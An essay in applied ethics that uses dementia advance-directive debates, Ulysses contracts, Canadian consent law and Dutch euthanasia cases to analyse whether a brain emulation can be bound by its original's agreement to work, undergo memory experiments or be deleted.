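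One of Dworkin's two arguments for following Margo's directive is about what is good for her. He distinguished experiential interests, in having experiences that feel good, from critical interests, in having the things one values come about. An adult who no longer enjoys dolls gains nothing if someone satisfies her childhood interest in playing with them. But if a sailor cared about preserving his wooden boat, others can look after it for his sake even after he dies. Dworkin thought critical interests matter more, so if Margo once judged that spending the end of her life with dementia would be degrading, then on his view letting her die serves her most important interests, even though she no longer understands them.

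Dworkin's other argument, in *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), starts from the question of why we let people make choices that seem bad for them. He thinks autonomy matters because it makes each person responsible for shaping a life around their own values and character. He rejects the explanation that people usually know their own interests best, since we also let people smoke who agree that smoking is bad for them. That explanation would give directives little force, because people are poor judges of situations they have never been in. On Dworkin's account, people who care about the shape of their whole lives will care how those lives end, so respecting their autonomy includes following the instructions they left for a time when they could no longer decide. He calls this precedent autonomy.

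Dworkin accepts the theory's harsh consequence that if a patient with severe dementia pleads for treatment they once refused in a directive, respect for their autonomy requires doctors to withhold it. He allows that doctors might be unable to do this, or might have other good reasons to give in, but giving in would still violate the patient's autonomy. He also restricts the theory to actual past decisions about the circumstances the patient is now in. A family could not invoke precedent autonomy just because their father loved exercise and would have hated being bedridden.

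### Replies on behalf of the present patient

The law professor Rebecca Dresser objects that a surrogate is deciding how a patient's life will go from now on. Leaving Margo's earlier wishes unmet may be unfortunate, but nothing her doctors do today can change her past. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), Dresser argues that doctors should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. Her *Dementia Disability and Advance Medical Directives* (2018) adds that we have moral and legal duties to protect the interests of people living with disabilities, which also limit what a directive can demand.

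The example of the sailor's boat is a fair answer to the claim that nobody can satisfy a past interest. It is less persuasive as a comparison with Margo, because preserving the boat takes nothing from the dead sailor, whereas following Margo's directive would deprive her of a life she enjoys.

Hawkins (2014), in *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, sharpens the objection with the case of Rupina. Rupina knew a lot about Alzheimer's when she wrote her directive, including that some patients are happy. She just disliked the thought of her life ending with dementia. She is now mostly content and has told her carers that she is afraid of dying. Hawkins thinks antibiotics would be best for her. People sometimes achieve exactly what they valued and find, by their own standards, that they are no better off, so they can be wrong about what is good for them even after careful thought. This answers only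 the first of Dworkin's arguments, and Hawkins leaves open whether respect for Rupina's autonomy should outweigh her good.

Patients as happy as Margo and Rupina are not typical. Hawkins notes that many people with Alzheimer's are often afraid or anxious, and Dowie imagines a Margo who screams all day. Dowie adds that even a contented Margo has a progressive disease, so a fairly quick and painless death now might spare her a great deal of suffering later. That is a good reason to take her directive seriously, but it depends on what her future would be like, not on whether her past decision has authority over it.

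In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), Agnieszka Jaworska disputes a premise in each of Dworkin's arguments. He assumed that patients like Margo can no longer form critical interests and have lost the capacity for autonomy. Jaworska separates the ability to hold values from the ability to act on them in complicated circumstances. Someone in the middle stages of Alzheimer's may forget things too quickly to organise an afternoon, yet still be convinced that her family matters or that helping others is good. She may once have prized independence above everything and asked to die if she lost it. If she now cares about her family instead, she has a critical interest in staying alive. Jaworska thinks the patient's surrogates should help her act on the values she still has.

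Others require even less of the patient. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin thinks it is enough that a patient can control their experiences by making choices, and *Advance decisions in dementia* argues that patients keep some right to make present choices because of the "sense of liberty" this gives them. Dworkin's defenders can reply that choosing soup over a sandwich is much less important than choosing how to live. They will find it harder to answer Jaworska, because her patient has a view about how to live.

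### The "someone else" problem

So far the argument has assumed that the patient is the person who signed the directive. Dresser was the first to object to this assumption, according to *Descendants and Advance Directives*. If identity depends on psychological continuity and severe dementia breaks that continuity, the signer no longer exists, and surrogates who follow her directive are letting her control a different individual. Allen Buchanan called this objection the "slavery argument", and David DeGrazia called it the "someone else" problem. Dworkin believes that identity survives even the most serious dementia, but he concedes that he would have to abandon many of his conclusions if it did not.

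DeGrazia replies that the objection assumes we are essentially persons. If we are instead some simpler kind of conscious being, Margo could stop being a person and still be the individual who signed the directive.

In *Advance directives and the personal identity problem*, Buchanan (1988) takes a compromise position. He thinks dementia destroys some of the preconditions for being a person, so doctors do not have to choose between the signer's wishes and the life of a new person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he and Dan Brock later argued that the signer has something like a property right over a successor who is not a person, much as people can decide what happens to their corpses. The comparison is doubtful if the successor is conscious, because a conscious successor, unlike a corpse, can be frightened. Buchanan and Brock accept that nobody has this right over a successor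 who is still a person.

Jeff McMahan thinks concern for one's own past and future should weaken as the psychological connections to them weaken, even if one remains the same individual. The woman who signed the directive and the woman in the care home would then have little stake in each other's interests. DeGrazia answers that the signer can have more reason for concern if she regards the later stage as a real part of her life story. But as Jaworska points out in the encyclopedia, people cannot acquire self-interested reasons to care about a stranger by adding the stranger to their story.

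Margo has kept her body but lost much of her mind. If the scan worked, the emulation has the signer's whole mind but a new body and new surroundings. So a theory of personal identity that supports Margo's directive may undermine Ana's agreement. On biological views, Margo is certainly the woman who signed, but the emulation is not Ana. On psychological views, the emulation has a much better claim to be the signer than a patient with severe dementia does.

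This continuity supports the company's first premise but not its third, because the emulation has also kept the ability to decide for itself. The company also cannot rely on Buchanan and Brock's property right, because the emulation is a person.

### Why capacity decides the matter

Dworkin tests his theory on three versions of a case. A Jehovah's Witness has signed a formal document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later weakens and asks for one. An accident then leaves him needing blood to survive.

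- The man has capacity, finds that he wants to live, and pleads for the transfusion. Dworkin thinks the doctors should give it.
- The accident has deranged him, and he demands the transfusion in that state. If he would recover his senses and be appalled, Dworkin thinks giving it would violate his autonomy.
- The man has capacity and pleads for the transfusion, but everyone is confident that he will be appalled tomorrow. Dworkin thinks the doctors should still give it.

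The man would regret the transfusion in both of the last two versions, so regret cannot explain why Dworkin treats them differently. The document is the same throughout, and the difference is whether the man has capacity when he asks for the transfusion. His plea cancels the document only if he has capacity, because only then is it a new exercise of autonomy. Precedent autonomy therefore protects a past decision only if the person did not change his mind "while he was still in charge of his own life".

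The emulation in the main example is like the Witness who has capacity when pleading. By Dworkin's reasoning, its refusal cancels any directive Ana gave about its treatment, even if the company could show that the emulation would later regret refusing. This would hold even if the emulation were only losing its nerve, because Dworkin thinks people who have the general capacity to live by their convictions can exercise autonomy even when they give in to temptation.

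Dworkin, Jaworska and Dresser disagree only about patients who have lost capacity. The table shows whose wishes or interests each would favour when earlier instructions conflict with the patient's present life.

| Patient | Dworkin | Jaworska | Dresser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has capacity and has changed their mind | The present decision | The present decision | The present decision |
| Cannot run their own life but still holds values | The earlier instructions | The present values | Present interests, at least if the patient still enjoys life |
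| Has simple pleasures but no longer holds values | The earlier instructions | Depends on how much is at stake on each side | Present interests, at least if the patient still enjoys life |

The company might argue that the emulation lacks capacity in Dworkin's sense. He suggests that someone may have lost the capacity for autonomy if their choices contradict each other, or perhaps if they break radically with the person's earlier values. Ana was eager to take part in the project and the emulation does not want to, so the company could say that the emulation is not in charge of its life.

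But a radical change of values can't be enough for earlier wishes to override present ones. An adult who converts to the Jehovah's Witnesses may break with almost everything they used to believe, but doctors must still respect their refusal of blood. The emulation may not even have changed its values. Ana could have cared about her freedom all along and failed to realise how little of it she would have in the data centre.

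Dworkin's theory doesn't support the labour clause either, because it explains why surrogates should follow instructions about a patient's care, not how anyone could make their later self work. To enforce the other two clauses against a competent refusal, the company would need a different theory, perhaps one about agreements people make specifically to override their own later refusals.

### An emulation that wakes damaged

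Suppose instead that the scan lost some connections and the emulation wakes frightened. It forgets within minutes whatever anyone tells it. It agrees to a proposal, then rejects the same proposal when a technician repeats it. But it recognises a photograph of Ana's brother and keeps asking for him. This emulation is much more like the patients in the dementia debate, and here Ana's earlier wishes have some claim to be followed.

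Engineers might be able to repair a damaged emulation, which is a big difference from dementia. Gligorov and Vitrano (2011) think prior wishes may become obsolete when illness has greatly changed a patient's psychology and doctors cannot restore the patient's autonomy. Restoring an emulation's autonomy might only require finding an error in the reconstruction and running the model again. As long as repair is realistic, the emulation is less like Margo than like the deranged Jehovah's Witness who will recover. The company should pause the emulation, try to repair it, and then ask it what it wants.

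Pausing an emulation would let the people responsible for it put off deciding whether to follow the scanned person's earlier instructions, provided the storage is reliable and someone has a duty to restart the emulation. Margo's doctors can't put off their decision in this way because, as Dworkin pointed out in a passage that Dowie quotes, honouring her request and ignoring it are both irrevocable.

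The company's staff could treat refusal as a symptom and keep repairing the emulation until it agrees to work. They should aim to restore what the scan lost, using recordings and tests that Ana completed before the scan. Whoever decides whether the repair has succeeded should not know whether the emulation accepts the terms.

#### Who judges its capacity

Capacity can mean the ability to make a particular decision. Dworkin gives the example of a patient who can't manage complicated business affairs but can understand the choice between staying at home and entering an institution. A damaged emulation might likewise be unable to follow how interest builds up on a $2 million debt but still understand that a researcher wants to change its memories. It could then refuse the trial on its own behalf.

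Dworkin thinks precedent autonomy depends on the broader ability to organise a life around a coherent set of values. He adds that a patient who is lucid only now and then, and wants something different each time, does not have this ability "periodically", because a person can have it only over a stretch of time. A company could easily abuse this requirement by restarting the emulation from the same saved file every morning, so that it never ran long enough to show that its wishes were stable. To assess the emulation fairly, assessors would have to watch it run without interruption, probably for weeks. A company that caused the incapacity should gain no authority from it.

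The company should not judge whether the emulation has capacity, because a finding of incapacity would remove the emulation's power to refuse. Ana could ask for an independent assessor in her agreement and name a proxy, such as her brother, to decide for the emulation if it woke without capacity. The President's Council on Bioethics, which advised the American government, thought no legal document could replace "wise and loving choices, made on the spot". This is even more true of emulations, since the first people to sign could hardly foresee all the ways a scan might go wrong. If Ana survived the scan, she would know the emulation's values better than anyone, but she would be a poor proxy if the company were still paying her.

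#### Which clauses could apply

The labour clause does not apply here, because a proxy decides how others should care for someone, and that does not include putting them to work for a creditor. An emulation that forgets its instructions within minutes could not do the work anyway.

When Ana accepted the experiments clause, she presumably pictured an emulation that would understand the trials and could object to them. Dworkin requires a decision about the circumstances that have arisen, so her consent to memory trials doesn't cover performing them on a confused emulation. She could have specified, for example, that if she woke damaged, researchers could study the fault to make later scans safer. Buchanan and Brock (2012), in *Advance directives, personhood, and personal identity*, count altruism among the values that directives can serve, so such an instruction would deserve some weight. Engineers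 could find and repair the damage without it, because that is in the emulation's own interests.

Ana's deletion clause does not mention damage, but suppose she had also asked the company to erase her if she woke permanently unable to make decisions. If the emulation were in constant terror and nobody could repair it, Dworkin would follow her instruction, and Dresser might well agree because the emulation was suffering. If the emulation were content, they would disagree, as they do about Margo and as others do about Dutch patients who request euthanasia in advance. Jaworska's argument seems the most persuasive here. An emulation that keeps asking for its brother still has a relationship it values, which is a good reason to keep it running and let him visit.

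An indefinite pause would suit the terrified emulation better than the contented one, because it would stop the terror and leave open the chance of a better repair. For the contented emulation, a pause that never ended would be about as bad as deletion.

#### How much its distress counts

On Dworkin's theory, an emulation without capacity cannot cancel Ana's instructions by protesting, but its distress still matters. Dworkin notes that opposing patients' wishes, even unwise ones, can agitate them so much that it does more harm than good. Hawkins similarly notes that Rupina would notice her carers withholding treatment and understand that she was in danger. If the damaged emulation screams whenever researchers prepare a trial, they should stop, whatever Ana wrote, because the trial is not for its benefit. Its fear is a weaker reason to stop a repair that would probably restore its capacity,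 just as a confused patient's fear is a weaker reason to withhold an injection the patient needs.

Ana's reason for wanting deletion also matters. Jaworska argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that a fairly weak earlier preference for death should not outweigh a later self's strong interest in living, even if the later self is no longer a person. Saving her family the storage fees would be a poor reason to erase an emulation that is afraid of dying. Ana would have a stronger claim if she had thought it degrading to exist as a damaged version of herself, but Jaworska thinks an interest in survival can outweigh even that kind of concern.

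Technicians could also hide the distress or remove it. If they disconnected the emulation's voice, it would suffer just as much, but nobody would hear it. If they edited out its fear of deletion, it would be calmer, but deletion would still deprive it of whatever it enjoyed about its life. The damage could also mislead them, since a faulty emulation might scream without being in pain or be in pain without showing it. So an assessor would have to examine the activity inside the model as well as what the emulation says and does.

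## Ulysses contracts and binding oneself against a later refusal

Suppose Ana had added a sentence to her agreement asking the company to ignore her if she changed her mind. Precedent autonomy could not support this request, because it protects earlier wishes only against refusals made without capacity. But people sometimes make agreements specifically to override their own later refusals. Doctors and philosophers call these Ulysses contracts, after the Roman name for Odysseus.

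### How a Ulysses contract works

A Ulysses contract has four parts. The person describes a change they expect in themselves and a trigger that shows it has begun. They authorise someone to override their objections in stated ways, and they set an end point, after which their own decisions count again. Odysseus expected the sirens' song to change what he wanted. The trigger was coming within earshot, the sailors' job was to keep him tied to the mast, and the arrangement ended when the ship had passed.

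The economist Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, treats such arrangements as ways of managing oneself. People who plan ahead usually want their later preferences to prevail. If they expect to want a late film, they book a hotel room with a television. But someone who expects to want the film and disapproves of watching it may ask for a room without one. Schelling says such people act as if two selves took turns in command, though he does not commit to the view that there really are two.

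There are three common reasons for siding with the earlier self. The later refusal may come from illness, the person may endorse the override afterward, or the earlier self may have been in a better position to judge, perhaps because it was calmer.

Schelling's main example comes from an early film of *Moby Dick*, in which three sailors hold Captain Ahab down while the ship's blacksmith burns the stump of his leg to seal the wound. Ahab begs them not to. Schelling stresses that until the iron touched him, Ahab understood exactly what was happening and what an unsealed wound would do. Yet hardly anyone thinks the sailors should have let him go, and Ahab later seems to bear them no grudge. The scene is a better precedent for the company than anything in the dementia debate, because Ahab had capacity and the sailors still seem right to have overruled him.

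Schelling first thought this an easy case, since he would thank the sailors if he were Ahab. He then doubted what his thanks would prove. If you hurt one person to save another, the second person's gratitude does not show that you did right, and the Ahab who gives thanks is no longer the one in pain. Schelling wonders whether, if he recovered, thanked his rescuers and then learned that they had to burn his other leg too, he would withdraw his thanks for fear that they would do it again. He concludes that he cannot weigh the pain against the years of life, and is simply siding with the Ahab who wants to live. Looking for the true self may not help, because "both selves can be authentic".

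He also points out that he writes about getting up in the morning only when he is already awake, so the self that would rather stay in bed has no say in what he writes. Similarly, anyone who drafts a Ulysses contract sets its terms without input from the person who will have to live under it.

Sun, who thinks a frightened person keeps the power to protect their body, would presumably say the sailors wronged Ahab. If they did not wrong him, it is probably because the pain was brief, the life they saved was his own, and they had nothing to gain.

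The law gives people little help in binding themselves, because a promise to oneself has no legal force. Schelling notes that an American who checks into a weight-loss camp cannot authorise the staff to keep them there when they ask to leave. They can agree to pay only if the staff succeed in keeping them, but they can still walk out. By contrast, someone who enlists in the army cannot simply change their mind, because they have bound themselves to another party with its own interest in the contract.

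### Self-binding directives in psychiatry

Ulysses contracts are most developed in psychiatry, where they are known as self-binding directives. A person who has severe episodes of illness, often bipolar disorder, consents in advance to compulsory admission or treatment in a future crisis. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a German study, explains that the patient and a member of the treatment team both sign the directive, and that the patient cannot revoke it in the circumstances it covers. German law does not explicitly provide for such directives.

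*Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* (2025) describes the Dutch rules on advance directives. Since 1995, people in the Netherlands have been able to refuse treatment for physical or mental conditions through a binding advance directive. But if someone with a mental health condition poses a risk of serious harm to themselves or others, the compulsory mental healthcare act (Wvggz) applies. If its criteria are met, clinicians can treat the person despite their objections and any advance refusal. Patients can also use self-binding directives, which the Dutch have regulated since 2008, to request specific treatments in advance. A Dutch psychiatric patient's advance request for treatment is therefore more secure than an advance refusal.

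Few Dutch patients have completed a self-binding directive, and according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (2023), clinicians rarely provide compulsory care based on one. So even the Netherlands, which has long-standing rules for these directives, offers little evidence about whether patients are better off or grateful afterwards.

There is better evidence about what patients think of the idea. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed an online survey that the charity Bipolar UK sent to its mailing list in 2017. Of 932 respondents who reported a professional diagnosis of bipolar disorder, 77% said it was a good idea for a person to have their advance care plan respected even if they no longer agreed with it during an episode of illness, 13% were neutral and 10% said it was not.

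Gergel and colleagues examined the reasons that 565 of them gave. Among the 463 supporters in this group, 89% said that illness distorts their thinking, while far fewer mentioned practical benefits such as getting treatment or reducing risk. One wrote that they want to die only when depressed. Another said that giving staff permission to detain them "gives back the power to me".

About half of the 65 opponents raised practical problems, for example that a plan might be out of date by the time anyone used it. Two-fifths said that their thinking when unwell was still valid. One enjoyed being manic, found it productive, and worried that a psychiatrist would press them to agree to treatment for it. Another wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human". A few opponents, by contrast, trusted doctors to judge a crisis as it happened and did not want an old document to get in the way.

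The 77% figure probably overstates support among people with bipolar disorder. Only 5.6% of people on the mailing list, including carers, completed the survey, and those already interested in advance planning were more likely to respond. The question also began by saying that some people think self-binding is a good idea, and it did not mention force. The reasons respondents gave are more informative because many had relevant experience. Of those who gave reasons, 62% had been in hospital for their mental health and about a third had been formally detained. *Why have I not been told about this?* (Hindley and colleagues, 2019), an earlier analysis of the same survey, found that interest in self-binding was associated with having had compulsory treatment and with trusting mental health services.

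Even this support does not extend to the kind of contract the company needs, because the emulation has capacity when it refuses. Gergel and colleagues found that most respondents, whichever side they took, seemed to assume that a directive would apply only once the person's capacity was impaired. According to *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder*, however, the contracts that writers have proposed are usually meant for patients who are most likely still legally competent. The company would need a contract of this more controversial type.

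### Advance consent in *R. v. J.A.*

Canadian law rejects advance consent to sexual activity during unconsciousness, even when the person never objects. In *R. v. J.A.* (2011), a woman had agreed to let her long-term partner choke her until she passed out. When she regained consciousness, he was performing a sexual act on her. The trial judge found that she had not agreed to the act and that, in any case, nobody could consent in advance to sexual activity while unconscious. An appeal court disagreed on both points and dismissed the charges. The Supreme Court of Canada restored the conviction by six votes to three.

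The only question left for the Supreme Court was whether advance consent could be legally valid. Chief Justice McLachlin, writing for the majority, said that Canada's Criminal Code requires a conscious, operating mind throughout. ABlawg's *Consciousness and Consent in Sexual Assault Cases* summarises her reasons:

- People have a right to change their minds at any point during sex, and an unconscious person cannot use it.
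- The partner has no way of checking whether an unconscious person still agrees.
- If the partner departs from what they agreed, the unconscious person cannot object and may never find out.

Supporters of advance consent compared it with consent to surgery under anaesthetic. The majority replied that Parliament had made special rules for sexual activity. It accepted that the result might seem unrealistic in some situations, but said that changing the law was up to Parliament.

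Justice Fish, in dissent, said the majority was treating the woman's yes as a no. He thought this deprived women of the freedom to choose sexual adventures that do no proven harm, and would make it a crime to kiss a sleeping spouse even if the spouse had expressly agreed beforehand. He read the code as keeping advance consent in force unless the person revokes it.

His argument about freedom is serious, but ABlawg notes that he left out important context. The man already had two convictions for assaulting the same woman, and the trial judge thought her retraction of her complaint was typical of domestic violence. A rule allowing advance consent gives an easy defence to someone who has that much power over another person. Parliament later strengthened the majority's position. Since December 2018, the Criminal Code's section on the *Meaning of consent* has stated that consent must be present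 when the sexual activity takes place and that an unconscious person does not consent.

Ana's emulation would win on either side's reasoning because it is awake and refusing, whereas the judges disagreed about someone who was unconscious and silent. The majority required consent to continue throughout, and the emulation is not consenting. The dissenters held that earlier consent lasts until the person revokes it, which the emulation has done.

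Their disagreement would matter if researchers altered an emulation's memory during a pause and the emulation had raised no objection. The company could compare this with surgery under anaesthetic, and the majority's rule covers only sexual activity. But the majority's practical concerns apply strongly here, because a paused emulation cannot stop the researchers and, if they have edited its memory, may be unable to tell afterwards whether they kept to the agreed terms.

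### Whether Ana's agreement could be a Ulysses contract

The table compares a psychiatric directive with Ana's agreement, including her added sentence about ignoring later refusals.

| | Psychiatric directive | Ana's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Expected change | An episode of illness, often like earlier ones | Waking as an emulation, which she has never done |
| Trigger | Signs of the illness | Any refusal |
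| Override | Admission and treatment | Work, memory trials and deletion |
| End point | Recovery | The end of ten years' work, or deletion |
| Main beneficiary | The patient | The company |

The trigger in Ana's agreement is already a problem, because the emulation's refusal is the only sign that anything has changed. A psychiatrist can look for signs of mania other than the patient's refusal of treatment, just as the sailors could tell when the ship was near the sirens. If the company could treat the refusal as a symptom, the emulation would have no way to refuse for good reasons. It has good reasons to refuse, because someone can object to working for ten years without the right to leave, or to having strangers edit their memory, without being ill.

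It is also hard to argue that Ana was the better judge. People with bipolar disorder can draw on earlier episodes when they write their directives, and Circe had warned Odysseus about the sirens, but Ana had never been an emulation. Unless the scan lost something, the emulation knows everything she knew when she signed, including her reasons, and also knows what waking in the data centre is like. Schelling imagines a patient who makes someone promise to let the patient die in certain gruesome circumstances, whatever the patient says later. When the time comes, the patient pleads that the self who demanded this "couldn't know what I know now". Schelling leaves the dilemma unresolved, but in the emulation's case the plea would clearly be true.

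The company can fairly reply that Ana saw the whole bargain when she signed, whereas the emulation has already received the benefit and has only the labour left to do, so it has an obvious motive to find the terms unreasonable. But this argument is about fairness to the company, which makes the labour clause more like army enlistment than like the ropes around Odysseus. The company would therefore need to defend the clause as an ordinary contract.

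Later gratitude would not do much to justify ignoring the emulation's refusal either, even where the emulation survives to feel it. Its gratitude would prove no more than Ahab's, even if the company had done nothing to influence it. But if the emulation said after ten years of labour that it was glad the company had ignored its refusal, the company would have controlled its surroundings throughout that time and, under the experiments clause, might have altered its memory.

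The sailors who held Ahab had nothing to gain, while the company would receive the work, the research results and eventually its computers back. A psychiatric hospital may also benefit from a compliant patient, but the treatment is supposed to help the patient. Schelling's strongest worry about enforceable vows is that powerful people would demand them. If couples could give up the right to divorce when they applied for a marriage licence, he asks, who would believe they had done so voluntarily? A scanning company could similarly make the override a condition of every scan, and a dying customer would have little choice but to sign.

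### *Permutation City*

Greg Egan's *Permutation City* (1994) opens with a more extreme version of this abuse. Paul Durham has made several emulations of himself ("Copies") for his own research. Each earlier Copy ended its existence within fifteen subjective minutes of waking. The latest wakes, panics and decides to do the same, but the software's exit, a cartoon parachute, doesn't work. His original had second thoughts on the night after the scan, paid someone to disable the exit and left a note in the parachute pack.

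The original seems to regard this as self-control. He reminds the Copy how much success matters to them both and trusts him to accept the situation with dignity. But he made the change after the scan, so the Copy doesn't remember agreeing to it, and does remember being unwilling to go ahead without a way out. Unlike Ulysses, the original has bound someone else, though he signed the note with the name they share.

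Durham could argue that he only enforced what he and his Copy had both wanted before the scan, to complete the research. Yet the Copy realises that he had prepared for the scan by thinking about the man who would stay outside, and had never properly faced what would happen to the one inside. After the scan, the original could remove the exit without fear because he no longer had to consider needing it himself. Ana would be in much the same position if she survived her scan and then sent the company stricter instructions.

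The opening also suggests a reason to delay granting a request for deletion. Within what seem to be a few hours, the Copy has eaten breakfast, gone for a walk and felt the sun on his skin, and he is no longer sure he wants to end his existence. He demands that the original treat him as an equal partner. His change of mind does not excuse what Durham did. A novel is not evidence about how emulations would behave, but someone who woke in such strange circumstances could plausibly ask for deletion in a panic and feel differently a few days later.

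### A first-week clause

Suppose Ana's agreement instead said that if the emulation asks for deletion during its first seven subjective days, its operators will wait until the week is over. If it asks again, they will comply. They cannot require it to work or take part in trials during the week, and any other refusal takes effect at once.

The clause has all the parts of a Ulysses contract. Ana expects to be disoriented, and the clause takes effect on waking, only delays deletion, and ends after a week. The emulation is also the main beneficiary, because it would lose a week if the delay were a mistake but everything if immediate deletion were.

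A delay also means that nobody has to decide which self is authentic. Schelling describes delay as the law's main protection against impulsive decisions, as when a legislature has to read a bill twice. The operators only have to ask the same person again, without showing that the emulation is ill or that Ana knew better.

Some people would still object to keeping a competent emulation running for a week after it asks to die. Dworkin's reasoning about the Jehovah's Witness suggests that the emulation's request should cancel the clause immediately. I think this objection fails if the week is tolerable, because the clause only postpones the emulation's decision.

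The case for waiting a week is much weaker if the emulation is in agony. Schelling could not say whether one hour of extreme pain is more than life is worth, and a week of waiting could mean 168 such hours. The operators should pause an emulation in this state while engineers look for a fault. But a pause cannot replace the whole week, because the emulation cannot adjust while it is not running.

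Waiting could also make the decision harder. In Egan's novel, the longer the earlier Copies waited, the more traumatic they seemed to find the decision. An emulation that has spent a week making friends might still want to die but find it more painful to say so. This is a reason to keep the delay short, and a month would be harder to defend than a week.

Ana's signature is only a small part of what justifies the clause. If a stranger who had signed nothing woke in a data centre and asked within ten minutes to be deleted, most people would probably want the operators to wait a few days. So the same delay would be defensible even if the emulation were not Ana. Her agreement helps by fixing the length of the delay in advance, and the emulation may find the wait easier to accept if it remembers thinking it sensible. But the company cannot use the clause as a precedent for requiring ten years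 of labour, because nobody would think it could impose that on a stranger.

An emulation running ten times faster than a biological brain would live through a week in about 17 hours. If the staff went home for eight hours, it would be alone for more than three subjective days. Someone independent of the company should be available throughout the week and should receive the second request. The clause would also have to forbid restarting the scan after a request for deletion, because a company could otherwise keep restarting emulations so that none got past its first week. Durham reran his earlier Copies hundreds of times, changing their surroundings in the hope that one would want to stay.

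## Deletion clauses and the Dutch euthanasia cases

Ana's deletion clause raises the opposite problem from an emulation's request to die. The project ends and the emulation wants to go on living, but the company has signed consent to erase it. The closest real precedent is a Dutch case. In 2016 a doctor ended the life of a woman with severe dementia, relying on a document she had signed earlier, although she had never said yes when the doctor asked whether she wanted help to die. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the doctor's acquittal. If any existing law would let the company carry out Ana's clause, it is probably Dutch euthanasia law.

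### The 2016 case

Wijsbek and Nys (2022), in *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia*, give the patient the pseudonym Mrs. Cornel. In 2012 she learned that she had Alzheimer's disease, which had killed her mother and two of her brothers. Her mother had spent her last twelve years in a nursing home, and Mrs. Cornel was determined to avoid the same end. She signed a standard euthanasia request and added a passage about dementia in her own words. Her family doctor and her geriatrician both thought she had capacity.

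That passage was ambiguous. In 2012 she asked for euthanasia when she was "still passably conscious" and could no longer live at home with her husband. In 2015 she changed this to "when I deem the time is right", but repeated that she definitely did not want to go into an institution for people with dementia. She might have meant that doctors should act once she needed a nursing home, or that she would choose the moment herself before then. The new wording may have come from medical advice. Her geriatrician had told her that the Royal Dutch Medical Association still required patients to confirm their wish before the procedure.

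The standard form also contained a sentence accepting the risk that a doctor might act on the request when Mrs. Cornel would have changed her mind had she been fully conscious.

In January 2016 Mrs. Cornel's family doctor judged that she no longer had the capacity to decide about euthanasia, and in March she entered a nursing home. She had worked in schools all her life and now gave the other residents tasks, as if they were her pupils. When staff intervened, she hit, bit and scratched them. At night she banged on doors looking for her husband. She told the staff about twenty times a day that she wanted to die. Yet when the home's geriatrician, Marinou Arends, asked whether to help her die, Mrs. Cornel looked bewildered and said that would be going too far. Arends asked three times, and Mrs. Cornel never said yes.

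Arends observed Mrs. Cornel for a month and consulted two independent doctors, the treatment team and the family. Everyone agreed that Mrs. Cornel was suffering unbearably and that her directive applied. On the morning of the procedure, Arends slipped a sedative into Mrs. Cornel's coffee without telling her, so that she would not panic or resist. Forty-five minutes later Mrs. Cornel was still half awake. Arends injected more sedative and then began injecting the drug that induces a coma. Mrs. Cornel half rose, her son-in-law laid her back down, and Arends injected the rest. In her report Arends wrote that the patient had resisted physically. She later said the movement could equally have been a shock reaction. At the time she had taken it for a reflex, and an anaesthetist later agreed.

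According to *Mutatis mutandis on euthanasia and advanced dementia in the Netherlands*, five bodies ruled on the case over four years. *First prosecution of a Dutch doctor since the Euthanasia Act of 2002* (Asscher and van de Vathorst, 2019) describes the early rulings. The regional euthanasia review committees (RTE in Dutch), which check every reported case, found that Arends had not met the legal requirements. They thought that she should have erred on the side of caution given the ambiguity, and that Mrs. Cornel might have been resisting when she sat up. A medical disciplinary court gave Arends a warning, its lightest penalty.

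Prosecutors then charged the doctor with ending a life on request and, alternatively, with murder. On 11 September 2019 a district court acquitted her. The judges found the directive clear enough when they read it alongside Mrs. Cornel's conversations with her doctors and family. They also thought it unreasonable to require confirmation from someone who no longer understood what euthanasia was.

On 21 April 2020 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal. It also set aside the disciplinary decision, because the disciplinary court had wrongly held that the directive left no room for interpretation. Neither ruling changed Arends's own position. The Dutch Supreme Court's *Physician permitted to grant a written request for euthanasia* (2020) explains that the procurator general had brought both appeals only to clarify the law.

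### What Dutch law requires

Ending someone's life at their request is still a crime in the Netherlands, punishable by up to twelve years in prison. A doctor is not liable if they report the death and meet six criteria. The request must be voluntary and well considered, and the suffering must be unbearable with no prospect of improvement. The doctor must have informed the patient, concluded with them that there is no reasonable alternative, consulted an independent doctor, and carried out the procedure with due medical care.

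Under Article 2(2) of the euthanasia act, anyone aged 16 or over who has capacity can write a euthanasia request in advance. If they later become unable to express their will, a doctor may treat the document as their request but doesn't have to. The act's other criteria still apply as far as the situation allows. Asscher and van de Vathorst note that 220 doctors declared in newspaper advertisements that they would never perform euthanasia on a patient who was unaware of it.

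In its summary of the criminal judgment, the Dutch Supreme Court (2020) kept several conditions for patients with advanced dementia:

- The document must specifically ask for euthanasia in a situation where dementia has left the patient unable to express their will. Doctors can use other evidence of the patient's intentions to interpret it.
- The patient must be suffering unbearably, with no prospect of improvement. Dementia can cause such suffering without any other illness.
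- The patient's words or behaviour can rule out euthanasia, for example by showing that their condition is not the one they described.
- The doctor has reason to consult two independent doctors beforehand instead of one.

The RTE then revised the Euthanasia Code, their guidance for doctors. A minister told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the law had not changed. The revision, the RTE's *Inlegvel EuthanasieCode 2018*, explains that the patient must be in the situation the written directive describes, and that the doctor must also establish that the patient is suffering now.

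Under the revised Code, the effect of an objection also depends on whether the patient could still express their will when they made it. If they could, doctors can take the objection as withdrawing the directive, and euthanasia cannot go ahead. A later objection cannot withdraw the directive, but doctors must consider what it reveals about the patient's condition and suffering. They do not have to ask a patient who can no longer express their will whether they want to live or die. The RTE have since updated the Code, most recently in January 2026.

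Quebec gives later objections more weight. Since 30 October 2024, people there have been able to make advance requests for medical aid in dying that apply after illness takes away their capacity. The province's Act respecting end-of-life care requires clinicians to respect a refusal even from a patient who no longer has capacity. If Mrs. Cornel had lived in Quebec, her statement that help to die would be going too far might well have been enough to stop the procedure.

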